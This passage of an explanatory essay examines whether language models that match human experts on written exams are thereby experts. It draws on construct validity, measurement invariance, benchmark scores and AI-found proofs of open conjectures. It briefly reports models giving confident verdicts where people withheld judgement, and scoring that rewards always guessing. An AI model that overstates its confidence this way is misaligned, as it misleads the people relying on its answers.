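# Does matching human experts on exams make an AI system an expert?

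## What an expert is expected to be, and what an exam certifies

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text and answer questions in ordinary language. The best of them now do as well as human specialists on many academic and professional exams. An AI system has exam parity when it scores as well as human experts on written questions with known answers. People who study the question disagree about whether exam parity makes a system an expert.

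When a hospital hires a newly licensed doctor, it assumes much more about her than her mark on the licensing exam. It expects her to treat the same illness the same way next week, to say when a case is beyond her, and to query a laboratory result that cannot be right. The exam tested little of this directly. If a language model gets the same mark on the same exam and the hospital makes the same assumptions about it, the hospital has only the mark to support them. A law firm would have the same difficulty with a model that had passed the bar exam, the test that American lawyers take before they may practise.

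### Six expert traits

The expert traits are the abilities and habits that people expect of an expert beyond correct answers. Six of them matter for the dispute.

- Consistency: a pharmacist who fills a prescription correctly on Monday also fills it correctly on Friday, with a queue at the counter.
- Calibration, or agreement between stated confidence and actual success: when a good weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains on about eight such days in ten. Abstention is a close relative. A family doctor who does not recognise a rash admits it and refers the patient.
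- Error detection: a bookkeeper sees that a total must be wrong before finding the entry that spoiled it.
- Problem formulation: a mechanic whose customer wants a third new battery in a year asks what is draining them.
- Know-how: a baker can feel when dough has had enough kneading, and could not write down a rule for it. Knowledge that a person uses in practice and cannot fully put into words is tacit knowledge.
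- Sustained work: a builder takes a house from foundations to roof over a year, and in month nine still remembers why the drain moved in month two.

A high mark doesn't logically guarantee any of these. Even consistency, which seems closest to plain accuracy, can be lower than accuracy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave models elementary questions in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single questions right, but averaged 85.8% when all four in a family had to be right.

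### What stands behind a licence

The exam is one of several steps to a medical licence, and the others take longer. A new doctor has spent years in medical school and on the wards, where senior doctors watched her examine patients, corrected her and eventually vouched for her. Would-be lawyers usually need a law degree, and American states also check their character. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* that board exams come at the end of medical school, so a pass usually implies that a person has a certain level of training. A model can pass the same exams without any of this training or vetting.

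The exam can be narrow because its score is one of several signs of competence. A supervisor, for example, has already seen whether the trainee asks for help at the right moment, so the examiners don't need to test for it.

Examiners also leave out what they can assume every candidate knows. The computer scientist Ernest Davis gave VentureBeat the example that animals are born, live for a while and die. No biology exam asks about this, yet nobody could run a laboratory or a barnyard without knowing it. Today's models would have no trouble with this example, but Davis's point still holds, because a mark reflects only what the examiners thought worth asking human candidates.

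### From a score to everything else

Psychologists who design exams use the word "construct" for an ability or trait that testers cannot observe directly and instead infer from scores. Medical competence and intelligence are both constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. A spelling test has little validity as a measure of medical competence, however carefully the examiners mark it.

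Test makers rely heavily on correlation to check validity. Two measures correlate when people who are high on one tend to be high on the other, as tall people tend to be heavier. In *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*, Roschelle describes how test makers write a large bank of questions, try them on a sample of people, and drop the ones that fail to separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. They then compare results on the finished test with other measures of the same people's performance. The better the two agree, the safer it is to infer a person's ability in the whole field from a few dozen questions.

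All the data in this routine come from people, and a correlation measured in one group may not hold in another. Among primary-school children, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have both bigger feet and more schooling. A teacher who knew nothing else about a class could use shoe size as a rough guide to who reads well, but it would be nearly useless for adults.

The reasoning that leads from exam parity to expertise can now be set out in full:

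1. Among people, high scores on expert exams go with the other expert traits.
2. The model scores as high as human experts on such exams.
3. A high score is as good a sign of the other traits in a model as it is in a person.
4. So the model probably has the other expert traits.

People tend to leave premise 3 unstated. Roschelle cites headlines such as "ChatGPT beats students on law school tests", which encourage readers to go straight from the first two premises to the conclusion. The word "probably" also matters, because a hospital has no proof that its new doctor knows her limits. It makes a reasonable bet that she does, and the question is whether the same bet is reasonable for a model.

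A person can also know a subject without having the other abilities that usually come with that knowledge. Roschelle once sat on a long flight beside a housepainter who had taught himself physics from encyclopedias. The man could talk about almost any part of the subject, but when the conversation went deeper he could not trace his answers back to first principles, and nobody would have taken him for a university physicist. He had learned physics in an unusual way, and the usual assumptions about what else he could do were wrong. Language models have also acquired their knowledge in an unusual way, though the comparison may not be fair to the models of late 2026, since Roschelle was writing about much weaker ones.

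### "PhD-level" models and their scores

AI systems had strong exam results before they were labelled experts. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report included strong results on bar exams, the mathematics part of the SAT (an American university entrance test), and reading and writing exams. VentureBeat and many other outlets discussed these results. Jabbour and colleagues describe GPT-4 and its rivals as scoring far above the human average on exams for financial analysts and doctors.

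Models took longer to reach the pass mark on specialist questions. *Navigating the digital transformation of healthcare learning through generative AI*, an editorial on research in health education, summarises a study in which Noda and colleagues gave models the self-assessment questions that Japanese kidney specialists use when they renew their certification. GPT-4 scored 51.2%, below the pass mark of 60%. A later OpenAI model, o1 pro, scored 81.3%.

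By August 2025 OpenAI was describing its models by level of education. Before the launch of GPT-5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student, while GPT-5 was like "a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. At the launch, PBS reported, Altman spoke of "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". OpenAI also promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" in its announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025).

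The doctorate is an odd yardstick, because universities award it mainly for a thesis, which means finding a question worth asking and working on it for years. Written exams play a small part. Altman's first remark was about how a conversation feels. Published scores support the more specific claim that models can answer questions that people with doctorates find hard.

Those scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens them to standardized tests and says they purport to measure anything from expertise in one field to general intelligence. Two benchmarks have been the usual reference points for expert knowledge.

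GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. According to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page kept by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, people with PhDs get 65% of them right and skilled non-experts with web access get 34%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets 96.3%, missing about seven questions, which puts it well above the PhDs on this test.

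*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is broader and harder, with 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 specialists. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, at 8.0%. In mid-2025, every reported score was still below 30%. By June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had reached 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them (typically web search and a place to run code), according to figures compiled by R&D World (2026).

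The climb from 8% to 64.5% is partly due to how the questions were chosen, since Phan and colleagues accepted a question only if leading models of the time had failed it. The 64.5% also includes help from tools. But faults in a test can also make scores too low. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed questions, reference answers and model responses from six physics benchmarks. They traced most of the audited answers first marked wrong to ambiguous questions, mistaken reference answers or bad grading. After they repaired or dropped the faulty items, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The higher figure covers only the questions that survived the review, but faults in the test evidently accounted for a good part of the model's apparent errors.

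A model may also score well because it memorised the questions, or something close to them, from its training text. VentureBeat described an experiment in which GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data was gathered, and far worse on newer ones. Phan and colleagues kept a set of questions private to detect such memorisation.

A human expert's score can also be harder to define than it sounds. Nobody specializes in a hundred subjects, so a total on Humanity's Last Exam has no natural human counterpart. Ordinary professional exams can raise the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Assessment* compared models on a Turkish medical exam with a human reference of 226 correct answers out of 240. That figure is the sum of the best basic-science result and the best clinical result, which may belong to different candidates. The paper warns against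 treating the comparison as evidence of parity.

Parity on text questions also does not automatically extend to the rest of an exam. The editorial on health education reports that four Chinese models each scored above 90% on the text questions of China's nursing licence exam, but only between 48% and 61% on image-based simulation questions. Those models are no longer the strongest, but the gap is a reason to keep the word "written" in the definition of exam parity.

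With these qualifications, premise 2 holds for a growing range of subjects. Artificial Analysis now lists both GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a revised set, HLE-Diamond, as the current one. Phan and colleagues foresaw high scores on Humanity's Last Exam and wrote that such scores would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

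The headline score on these exams also leaves out one expert trait, the willingness to admit not knowing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that the main score on Humanity's Last Exam gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by always guessing.

### Where the inference is open to attack

Most of the argument is therefore about the other two premises and the conclusion. Premise 1 is about whether the expert traits go together in people. This can be tested, and psychologists have measured how well exam results predict performance at work. If the link is weak, a high score is only modest evidence of expertise even in a doctor, and it can hardly be stronger evidence in a model.

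The main camps disagree about premise 3. Some hold that matching experts on hard questions is strong evidence of expertise in a machine too, which requires premise 3 or something close to it. Others hold that a human exam loses its meaning when a machine takes it, so they reject premise 3 outright. A third view is that nobody should infer expertise from exam scores at all, because a score shows only how well the system answered the exam's questions, and each expert trait needs its own test.

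Direct tests of models bear on the conclusion. They measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, whether it performs consistently, catches mistakes and recognises bad questions, and whether it has practical know-how and can carry a project through several days. A clear failure on one of these would also count against premise 3. If people with high scores nearly always have a trait that a model with the same score lacks, the score was a less reliable sign in the model than in the people.

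Finally, researchers can check whether language models that score higher on exams are also better calibrated, more consistent and better at long projects. If they are, that pattern could justify inferring expertise from exam scores without relying on the pattern seen in humans.

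## The view that matching experts on questions is strong evidence of expertise

People who think matching experts on exams is strong evidence of expertise usually start from how we judge one another. A patient cannot observe a doctor's understanding directly, so she judges it by what the doctor says and the problems the doctor solves. On this view, we should trust a machine that gives equally good answers about as much.

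The best-known recent case for judging machines this way is "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", published in Nature in February 2026. In it, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work at UC San Diego in fields from philosophy to computer science, conclude that large language models already have artificial general intelligence (AGI).

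### What the Nature comment claims

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that they look for both ability in many domains (breadth) and strong performance within each (depth). Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that the best models had already met the first two tiers.

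Others have since made similar claims with less argument. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that both their companies gain if customers believe them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives more of a reason in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), where he objects to a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics name a feat that would change their minds, then dismiss it when a model performs it and name another.

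All of these claims are about intelligence, which is different from expertise. A bright student in her first week of medical school has general intelligence, but no hospital would let her run a ward, even if she had memorised every textbook. So Chen and colleagues could be right about intelligence even if the models lacked most of the expert traits.

Some critics think that even the word "intelligence" covers too many different abilities. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the comment's title question is yes in one sense and no in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts that AI will combine superhuman insight with surprising errors that few humans would make, sometimes within a single field. Such a system might be intelligent and still be poorly described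 as an expert.

Still, the arguments for intelligence are the best material available for defending premise 3, the claim that a high score is as good a sign of the other traits in a model as in a person.

### The double standard

We credit other people with understanding without checking their brains. Chen and colleagues write that "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Models now behave, converse and solve problems at least as well as many people we readily credit with understanding. If this evidence is enough for a person, asking for more from a machine is a double standard unless somebody can name a relevant difference.

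In the discussion below the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that when a person gives a good answer, we also know that a human brain produced it and that she was not reading from a phone. He imagines a vast look-up table that lists a good reply to every possible message. The table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He also compares the case to buying apples. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but a shopper who learns that people have been making convincing imitations should look more closely.

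Maudlin is right that background knowledge affects how strongly an answer counts as evidence. The hospital in the previous section relied on such knowledge about its new doctor. But how much this knowledge weakens the evidence from a model's answer depends on the question. A model may well have memorised the answer to a published question, but this is much less likely for a new one. Maudlin makes the stronger claim that no output could be enough evidence by itself. He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being impossibly large, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is in dispute.

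Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, argues that language models differ from people because we know a mechanism that is enough to explain the models' behaviour, and we know of nothing comparable for people. That mechanism is predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), which engineers built the models to do. This objection seems weaker than Maudlin's, because "it predicts tokens" is equally true of a model that writes a correct proof and one that writes nonsense, so it cannot explain why one succeeds. Vannacci would accept that a system is AGI only if its behaviour went beyond what its known mechanism can explain, and it's hard to see how any machine could meet that condition.

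If the double-standard argument works, it supports crediting a model with understanding the subject of its answers, but Chen and colleagues' replies to critics show how little else it requires. When critics object that models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, Chen and colleagues reply that humans have false memories and biases too. To the objection that models don't set their own goals, they reply that the Oracle of Delphi spoke only when somebody consulted it. Both replies may be good defences of intelligence, but expertise requires more. Patients need a doctor who knows which of her memories to distrust, and a mechanic who answered only the question asked would have sold the customer a third battery.

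There is also some direct evidence that people and models can give the same answers but handle uncertainty differently. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's longer version of their reply in Nature) describes a 2025 experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave confident verdicts. Comparing only the verdicts would have missed this difference in calibration and abstention. The models are now old, though, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

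### Right answers to new questions

The next argument is meant to rule out the possibility that the model is just a look-up table. Suppose a model correctly answers many unpublished questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and chemistry, and none of the questions are multiple choice. It can't have memorized the answers, because they were never published. It is unlikely to have guessed so many correctly, and the same accidental clues in the wording are unlikely to help in such different subjects. The best remaining explanation is that the model is competent in those subjects.

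Organisers have begun to build tests along these lines. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models tackle ten research-level questions. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in an unfamiliar interactive environment with no written questions or instructions in words. The model has to work out the goal and how the environment behaves, so stored answers would be of little use. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

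The argument rebuts the crudest suspicion about exam scores, but it is limited because the best explanation of a set of answers only has to explain those answers. A model that can competently answer new questions would produce them whether or not it could also recognize its own limits or a flawed question. Astra's two scores also suggest that competence on long tasks can depend heavily on the equipment around the model.

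An average score can hide which tasks a system fails. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) ask readers to plot a system's success rate against the difficulty of the task. Two systems could each complete 90 of 100 tasks, with one failing the ten hardest and the other failing the ten easiest. Only the first has the profile that people expect from an expert, and an employer who gave the second one easy work because of its score would be surprised when it failed. Success on new questions can reveal which profile a model has only if the test includes easy ones.

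### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and newer models tend to beat older ones on most tests at once. A defender of this view can take this as a sign that the tests measure a common ability. Psychologists similarly infer from people's test results a general factor, a single statistical dimension behind many correlated scores. If models have such an ability, perhaps their consistency and calibration rise with it, and a high exam score would then be a sign of all three. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the debate about general intelligence in AI has mostly gone on without reference to the long psychological literature on this subject.

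The pattern is weaker support than it looks. Developers improve many things between one generation of models and the next, so two abilities can rise together without either depending on the other, as shoe size and reading ability do in growing children. The pattern also has exceptions. Dhar and colleagues compared scores on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that many researchers treat as a test of intelligence, with rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. A model that did better on one did not necessarily do better on the other. Finally, a correlation among tests of right answers doesn't establish whether models with high scores also have traits that those tests never measured.

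### Open conjectures

Defenders have their strongest evidence in mathematics, where models have proved things that no person had managed to prove.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős found that a grid gives more pairs if the unit is a well-chosen longer distance between its points. For example, 65 is the sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point well inside a large grid has sixteen others at distance √65. If the grid is shrunk until √65 becomes 1, each such point has sixteen partners instead of four. With the best choice of distance for each n, this method gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured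 that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found arrangements of points that disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, these arrangements of n points contain at least n^(1+δ) pairs that are one unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems from a distant branch of mathematics, and made the systems more complex as the number of points grew. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Will Sawin, explains that people had missed it because switching to another number system but keeping it fixed gives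 Erdős's old result again, so there seems to be no reason to continue.

A result like this shows several things that an exam score can't. There was no answer key, so the model couldn't retrieve a stored answer or match an examiner's expectations. Exam candidates can assume that a well-prepared person could answer each question in the time allowed. Here the model had to decide whether to try to prove or disprove the conjecture, and it went against the opinion of most experts. The human competition was also much stronger than a panel of PhDs. Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

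It is less clear how much originality the result took. Before it, Quattrociocchi and colleagues had dismissed AI solutions to Erdős's problems as rapid recombination of existing techniques, sometimes on questions that were open only because few people had looked. The complaint about neglected questions plainly doesn't apply to the unit distance problem, but the one about recombination has some support among the nine. Timothy Gowers, another of them, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need. If k yes-or-no hints would let the expert rebuild the proof in time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without the hints could try every combination. "Look for a counterexample" is one such hint. Gowers guessed that the list of hints would be fairly short in this case. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had asked a suitable group of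 experts to look for a counterexample, they would have found one with similar effort.

Gowers also bet that AI would soon solve problems that are harder to explain away, and he was right within five months. Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of k values and each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It states that, for large enough k, no fast method can reliably tell puzzles in which 99% of the constraints can hold together from puzzles in which at most 1% can, unless P = NP, which few experts believe. It makes the same claim for percentages as close to 100 and 0 as you like. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls the conjecture an iconic question in the study of how hard problems are to solve.

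OpenAI released an AI proof in October 2026, with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify line by line. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", according to text messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Inventing a new code is hard to describe as looking up known techniques. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the next month Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Critics use "stochastic parrot" to mean a model that only recombines patterns from its training text. Johnson describes the charge as implying that such models must fail on truly new problems, and in that form it is now untenable.

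### What a proof leaves open about the prover

These proofs are excellent evidence of mathematical ability and of some of the expert traits. A long proof is invalid if one step is wrong, so the model must have avoided or repaired its mistakes in the attempt that succeeded. Arul Shankar, who read the model's working on the unit distance problem, saw it consider a wide range of ideas quickly and then pursue the crucial one methodically. That looks like an expert's judgement about which approach is worth the time.

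Solving a hard problem doesn't establish that an AI system is consistent or well calibrated, because the public mostly sees the successes. Wood warns that the result does not show "all the times AI has claimed to have a proof" and been wrong. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said that the company had tried other major problems without success. These failures don't reduce the value of a correct proof, since mathematicians need to find it only once and can discard the failed attempts. A pharmacist who filled only one prescription in fifty correctly, however, would lose her licence, and a hospital has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to catch the errors.

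Erdős and Khot chose these problems, not the models, and OpenAI itself writes that people still "choose the problems that matter". Daniel Litt, another of the nine, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through lists of open problems, whereas a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at asking interesting questions too, but solving a conjecture isn't evidence of that skill.

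Experts also have to make their work usable by others. Moshkovitz found that the Unique Games paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and that its citations were often irrelevant. Yet when she asked Astra to state two key claims clearly, it assembled them from all over the paper. The model could evidently give a colleague the clear statements she needed, even though the paper did not provide them.

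The evidence on sustained work is similarly mixed. OpenAI's model produced its unit distance argument in one go, which is impressive but unlike a project that lasts for months. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of AI agents, language models connected to tools, that later worked on the same problem using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Over fifteen rounds, the team independently arrived at the central design of OpenAI's solution. Between rounds, software around the model carried forward the partial results, objections and failed attempts, which a human researcher would track with memory and a notebook.

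## The view that a human exam loses its meaning when a machine takes it

A critic of exam parity can accept that models solve problems nobody had solved before and still object to premise 3. Test makers learned what a mark on a medical exam means by studying people. On this view, nobody knows what the same mark means for a language model until researchers do similar studies of models, and few have.

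### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Suppose a schoolgirl gets 95% on a French vocabulary test. Her teacher concludes that she knows most of the words in the textbook, and is probably right. Her father's conclusion that she could rent a flat in Lyon is much less certain. Both rely on the same mark, so it makes little sense to ask whether the test is valid without saying what someone wants to conclude from it.

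Psychologists came to this position gradually, as Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity for traits such as depression. They distinguished it from criterion validity, which a test has if its scores predict an outcome such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis, and content validity, which it has if its questions cover the whole subject. In 1989 Samuel Messick argued that all three are evidence on the same question, whether a particular interpretation or use of the scores is justified.

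Michael Kane made this idea practical by asking test makers to write out each step from the mark to the conclusion and find evidence for it. For a medical licence, the steps lead from the candidate's answers to how she would do on similar questions, then to her knowledge of medicine, and finally to her ability to work safely with patients. A hospital that trusts a model because of its mark relies on the same steps, but the evidence for the later ones comes from human doctors.

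Denny Borsboom and colleagues define validity differently, calling a test valid if the trait it is meant to measure exists and differences in that trait cause differences in scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, the fullest statement of the view this section describes. The definition makes validity a property of the test again, but it doesn't answer the objection to premise 3, because scores can differ for one reason among people and for another among models. Sühr and colleagues suggest that models that do well on one benchmark may do well on others simply because they are bigger and had more training data.

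AI researchers often skip this work even for tests they designed themselves. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found patterns that undermine the claims people base on them.

### Equal scores, different traits

Psychologists often describe the relation between a trait and a score with a simple equation:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the score on an item, which can be one question or a group of them, and η is the person's level of the trait. The loading λ is how many marks each extra unit of the trait adds. The intercept τ is the average score of someone with none of the trait, and ε covers everything else, such as luck and tiredness.

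In a hypothetical example that ignores luck, three doctors score 60, 70 and 80 on a set of questions, and three models get the same three scores. If τ is 20 and λ is 10 for the doctors, the doctor who scored 80 has a trait level of (80 − 20) / 10 = 6. The table shows the trait levels behind the same scores if the questions work differently for models.

| Score | Doctors (τ = 20, λ = 10) | Models with a higher intercept (τ = 50, λ = 10) | Models with a higher loading (τ = 20, λ = 20) |
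|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 70 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

With the higher intercept, a model gets 50 marks without any of the trait, perhaps because it has memorised facts or picks up clues in the wording. With the higher loading, each unit of the trait earns a model twice as many marks. This might happen if models knew so many facts that a little clinical judgement was enough to earn many marks. In both cases, the model that ties with the best doctor has half as much of the trait as she does. Nobody could discover this from the total scores, since nobody can observe η directly.

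Measurement invariance is the condition that rules out such cases: test items relate to the underlying trait in the same way in two populations, so that equal scores mean the same thing. Sühr and colleagues give William Meredith's definition from 1993, which in the notation above is

F(x | η, g) = F(x | η)

where F is the distribution of scores and g is the group. Among candidates with the same level of the trait, in other words, the scores have the same distribution in every group. Researchers also test for weaker conditions, such as equal loadings alone. The models with the higher intercept would meet that one, and their scores would still mislead the hospital.

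A failure of invariance can be large or small. Sočan (2026) examines whether two individuals from different groups with the same score have the same expected level of the trait, which is the comparison a hospital would make. The error in this comparison can be fairly small when the test is highly and about equally reliable in both groups. An exam that fails a test of invariance may therefore still be useful, but someone has to measure how large the error is.

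### Wrong population, wrong construct

Sühr and colleagues describe two ways a human test can go wrong with a machine. One is a population mismatch, where both groups may have the trait, but the test makers worked out how scores relate to it (the loadings and intercepts) for only one of them. The SAT, for example, is designed for older teenagers, and a clever seven-year-old would do badly on it mainly because she has not yet had the lessons.

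In a construct mismatch, the trait that a test measures may not exist in the new group. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm might display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so even a reading of zero would not mean what it means for a person.

A population mismatch is easier to repair in principle than a construct mismatch, because researchers could collect answers from many models and estimate τ and λ again. In practice, they would first have to decide which models make up the population. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals, so a sample of a hundred models might resemble a sample of a hundred people from three families. Repairing a construct mismatch would require finding traits that suit models, and Sühr and colleagues want researchers to start looking for them.

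Construct mismatch doesn't seem to affect some of the expert traits. Calibration means the same thing for a doctor and a program, because anyone can calculate it from a list of answers and stated confidences. It is less clear that medical competence does, since in a doctor it includes examining patients and taking responsibility for decisions.

To demonstrate the problem, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire a hundred times. One statement describes a person who is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, this statement had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers (0.60 squared). For GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6%. The comparison is imperfect because a hundred runs of one model are more like one person filling in the form a hundred times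 than like a hundred people. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute.

### From personality tests to knowledge exams

Much of the published evidence against invariance comes from personality questionnaires like this one. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which Dorner and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not fall into the five groups that human answers form. In *Personality Without Persons?* (2026), Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues could not recover the five human dimensions either, and found that differences between models made up only 3% of the variation in scores. A model's answers also do not reliably predict its behaviour.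 In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2026), scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and sometimes indicated the opposite.

Some results are positive. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) used language models as stand-ins for people in surveys. The models' answers matched the human pattern well on a questionnaire about performance at work, and less clearly on others.

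These findings apply only partly to knowledge exams. A personality questionnaire asks candidates to describe themselves, and a statement such as "I like to go to parties" may have no true answer for a program, whereas a question about a drug dose has the same correct answer whoever takes the exam. A model's tendency to agree with everything would ruin its personality score but earn it few marks in pharmacology. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared 56 models with people on tests of personality and attitudes to risk, and it leaves open whether the results extend to other areas.

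A few researchers have now tested exams directly. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, borrowed a method that test makers use to find questions that are unfair to some group, such as people taking the test in a second language. For each question, the method compares students and chatbots who did equally well on the rest of the test:

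ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

P is the chance of a right answer, R is the score on the other questions, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If the question works the same way for both groups, β₂ and β₃ are zero. A non-zero β₂ corresponds roughly to a difference in intercept, and a non-zero β₃ to a difference in loading.

Zeinfeld and colleagues had 931 students' answers to a school chemistry test and more than 4,800 people's answers to the quantitative part of a university entrance exam. They ran six chatbots twenty times each, using an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions. As a check, they repeated the analysis fifty times with random groups of students in place of the chatbots. This produced no false alarms on the entrance exam but cast doubt on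 one of the ten flagged chemistry questions.

The chemistry results show that students and chatbots can get similar totals while doing well on different questions. Students averaged 71% and chatbots 76%. One question required candidates to apply the conservation of matter to a whole experiment and not just to a piece of metal. Only 48% of students got it right, against 98% of the chatbot runs. Another required candidates to realise that gas volumes measured under the same conditions are proportional to the amounts of gas, and students did better on it, with 78% against the chatbots' 37%. However, the chatbots' average combines old and new models, whose scores differed widely, and some questions depended on reading diagrams.

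García-Hidalgo (2026) used newer models and many more questions in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*. Spain holds parallel exams for entry to specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. García-Hidalgo gave the 839 valid questions from the January 2026 exams to GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, in twelve configurations that varied the prompt and, for GPT-5.2, the reasoning effort. The best configuration answered 94.8% of the questions correctly.

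García-Hidalgo then compared how hard each question was for people and for the models. A simulation predicted a correlation of 0.63 if the models were simply better candidates, with the same advantage on every question. The actual correlation was 0.40. The questions that are hard for models evidently differ somewhat from those that are hard for people, as one would expect if the intercepts differ from question to question. But all twelve configurations got about 81% of the questions right, so most of the questions gave little information about what is hard for models. The sample was also narrow, with four models from two companies.

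This evidence is enough to reject strict invariance for these exams. It doesn't establish whether a model knows less than a doctor with the same high mark or, if so, how much less.

### Licensing exams and hospital records

Medicine is the best place to find out what a model's exam mark predicts, because hospitals keep records of what doctors decided. Researchers have been slow to use these records. Alaa and colleagues found that 60% of the hundred most cited papers on medical language models tested the models on benchmarks made from medical exams.

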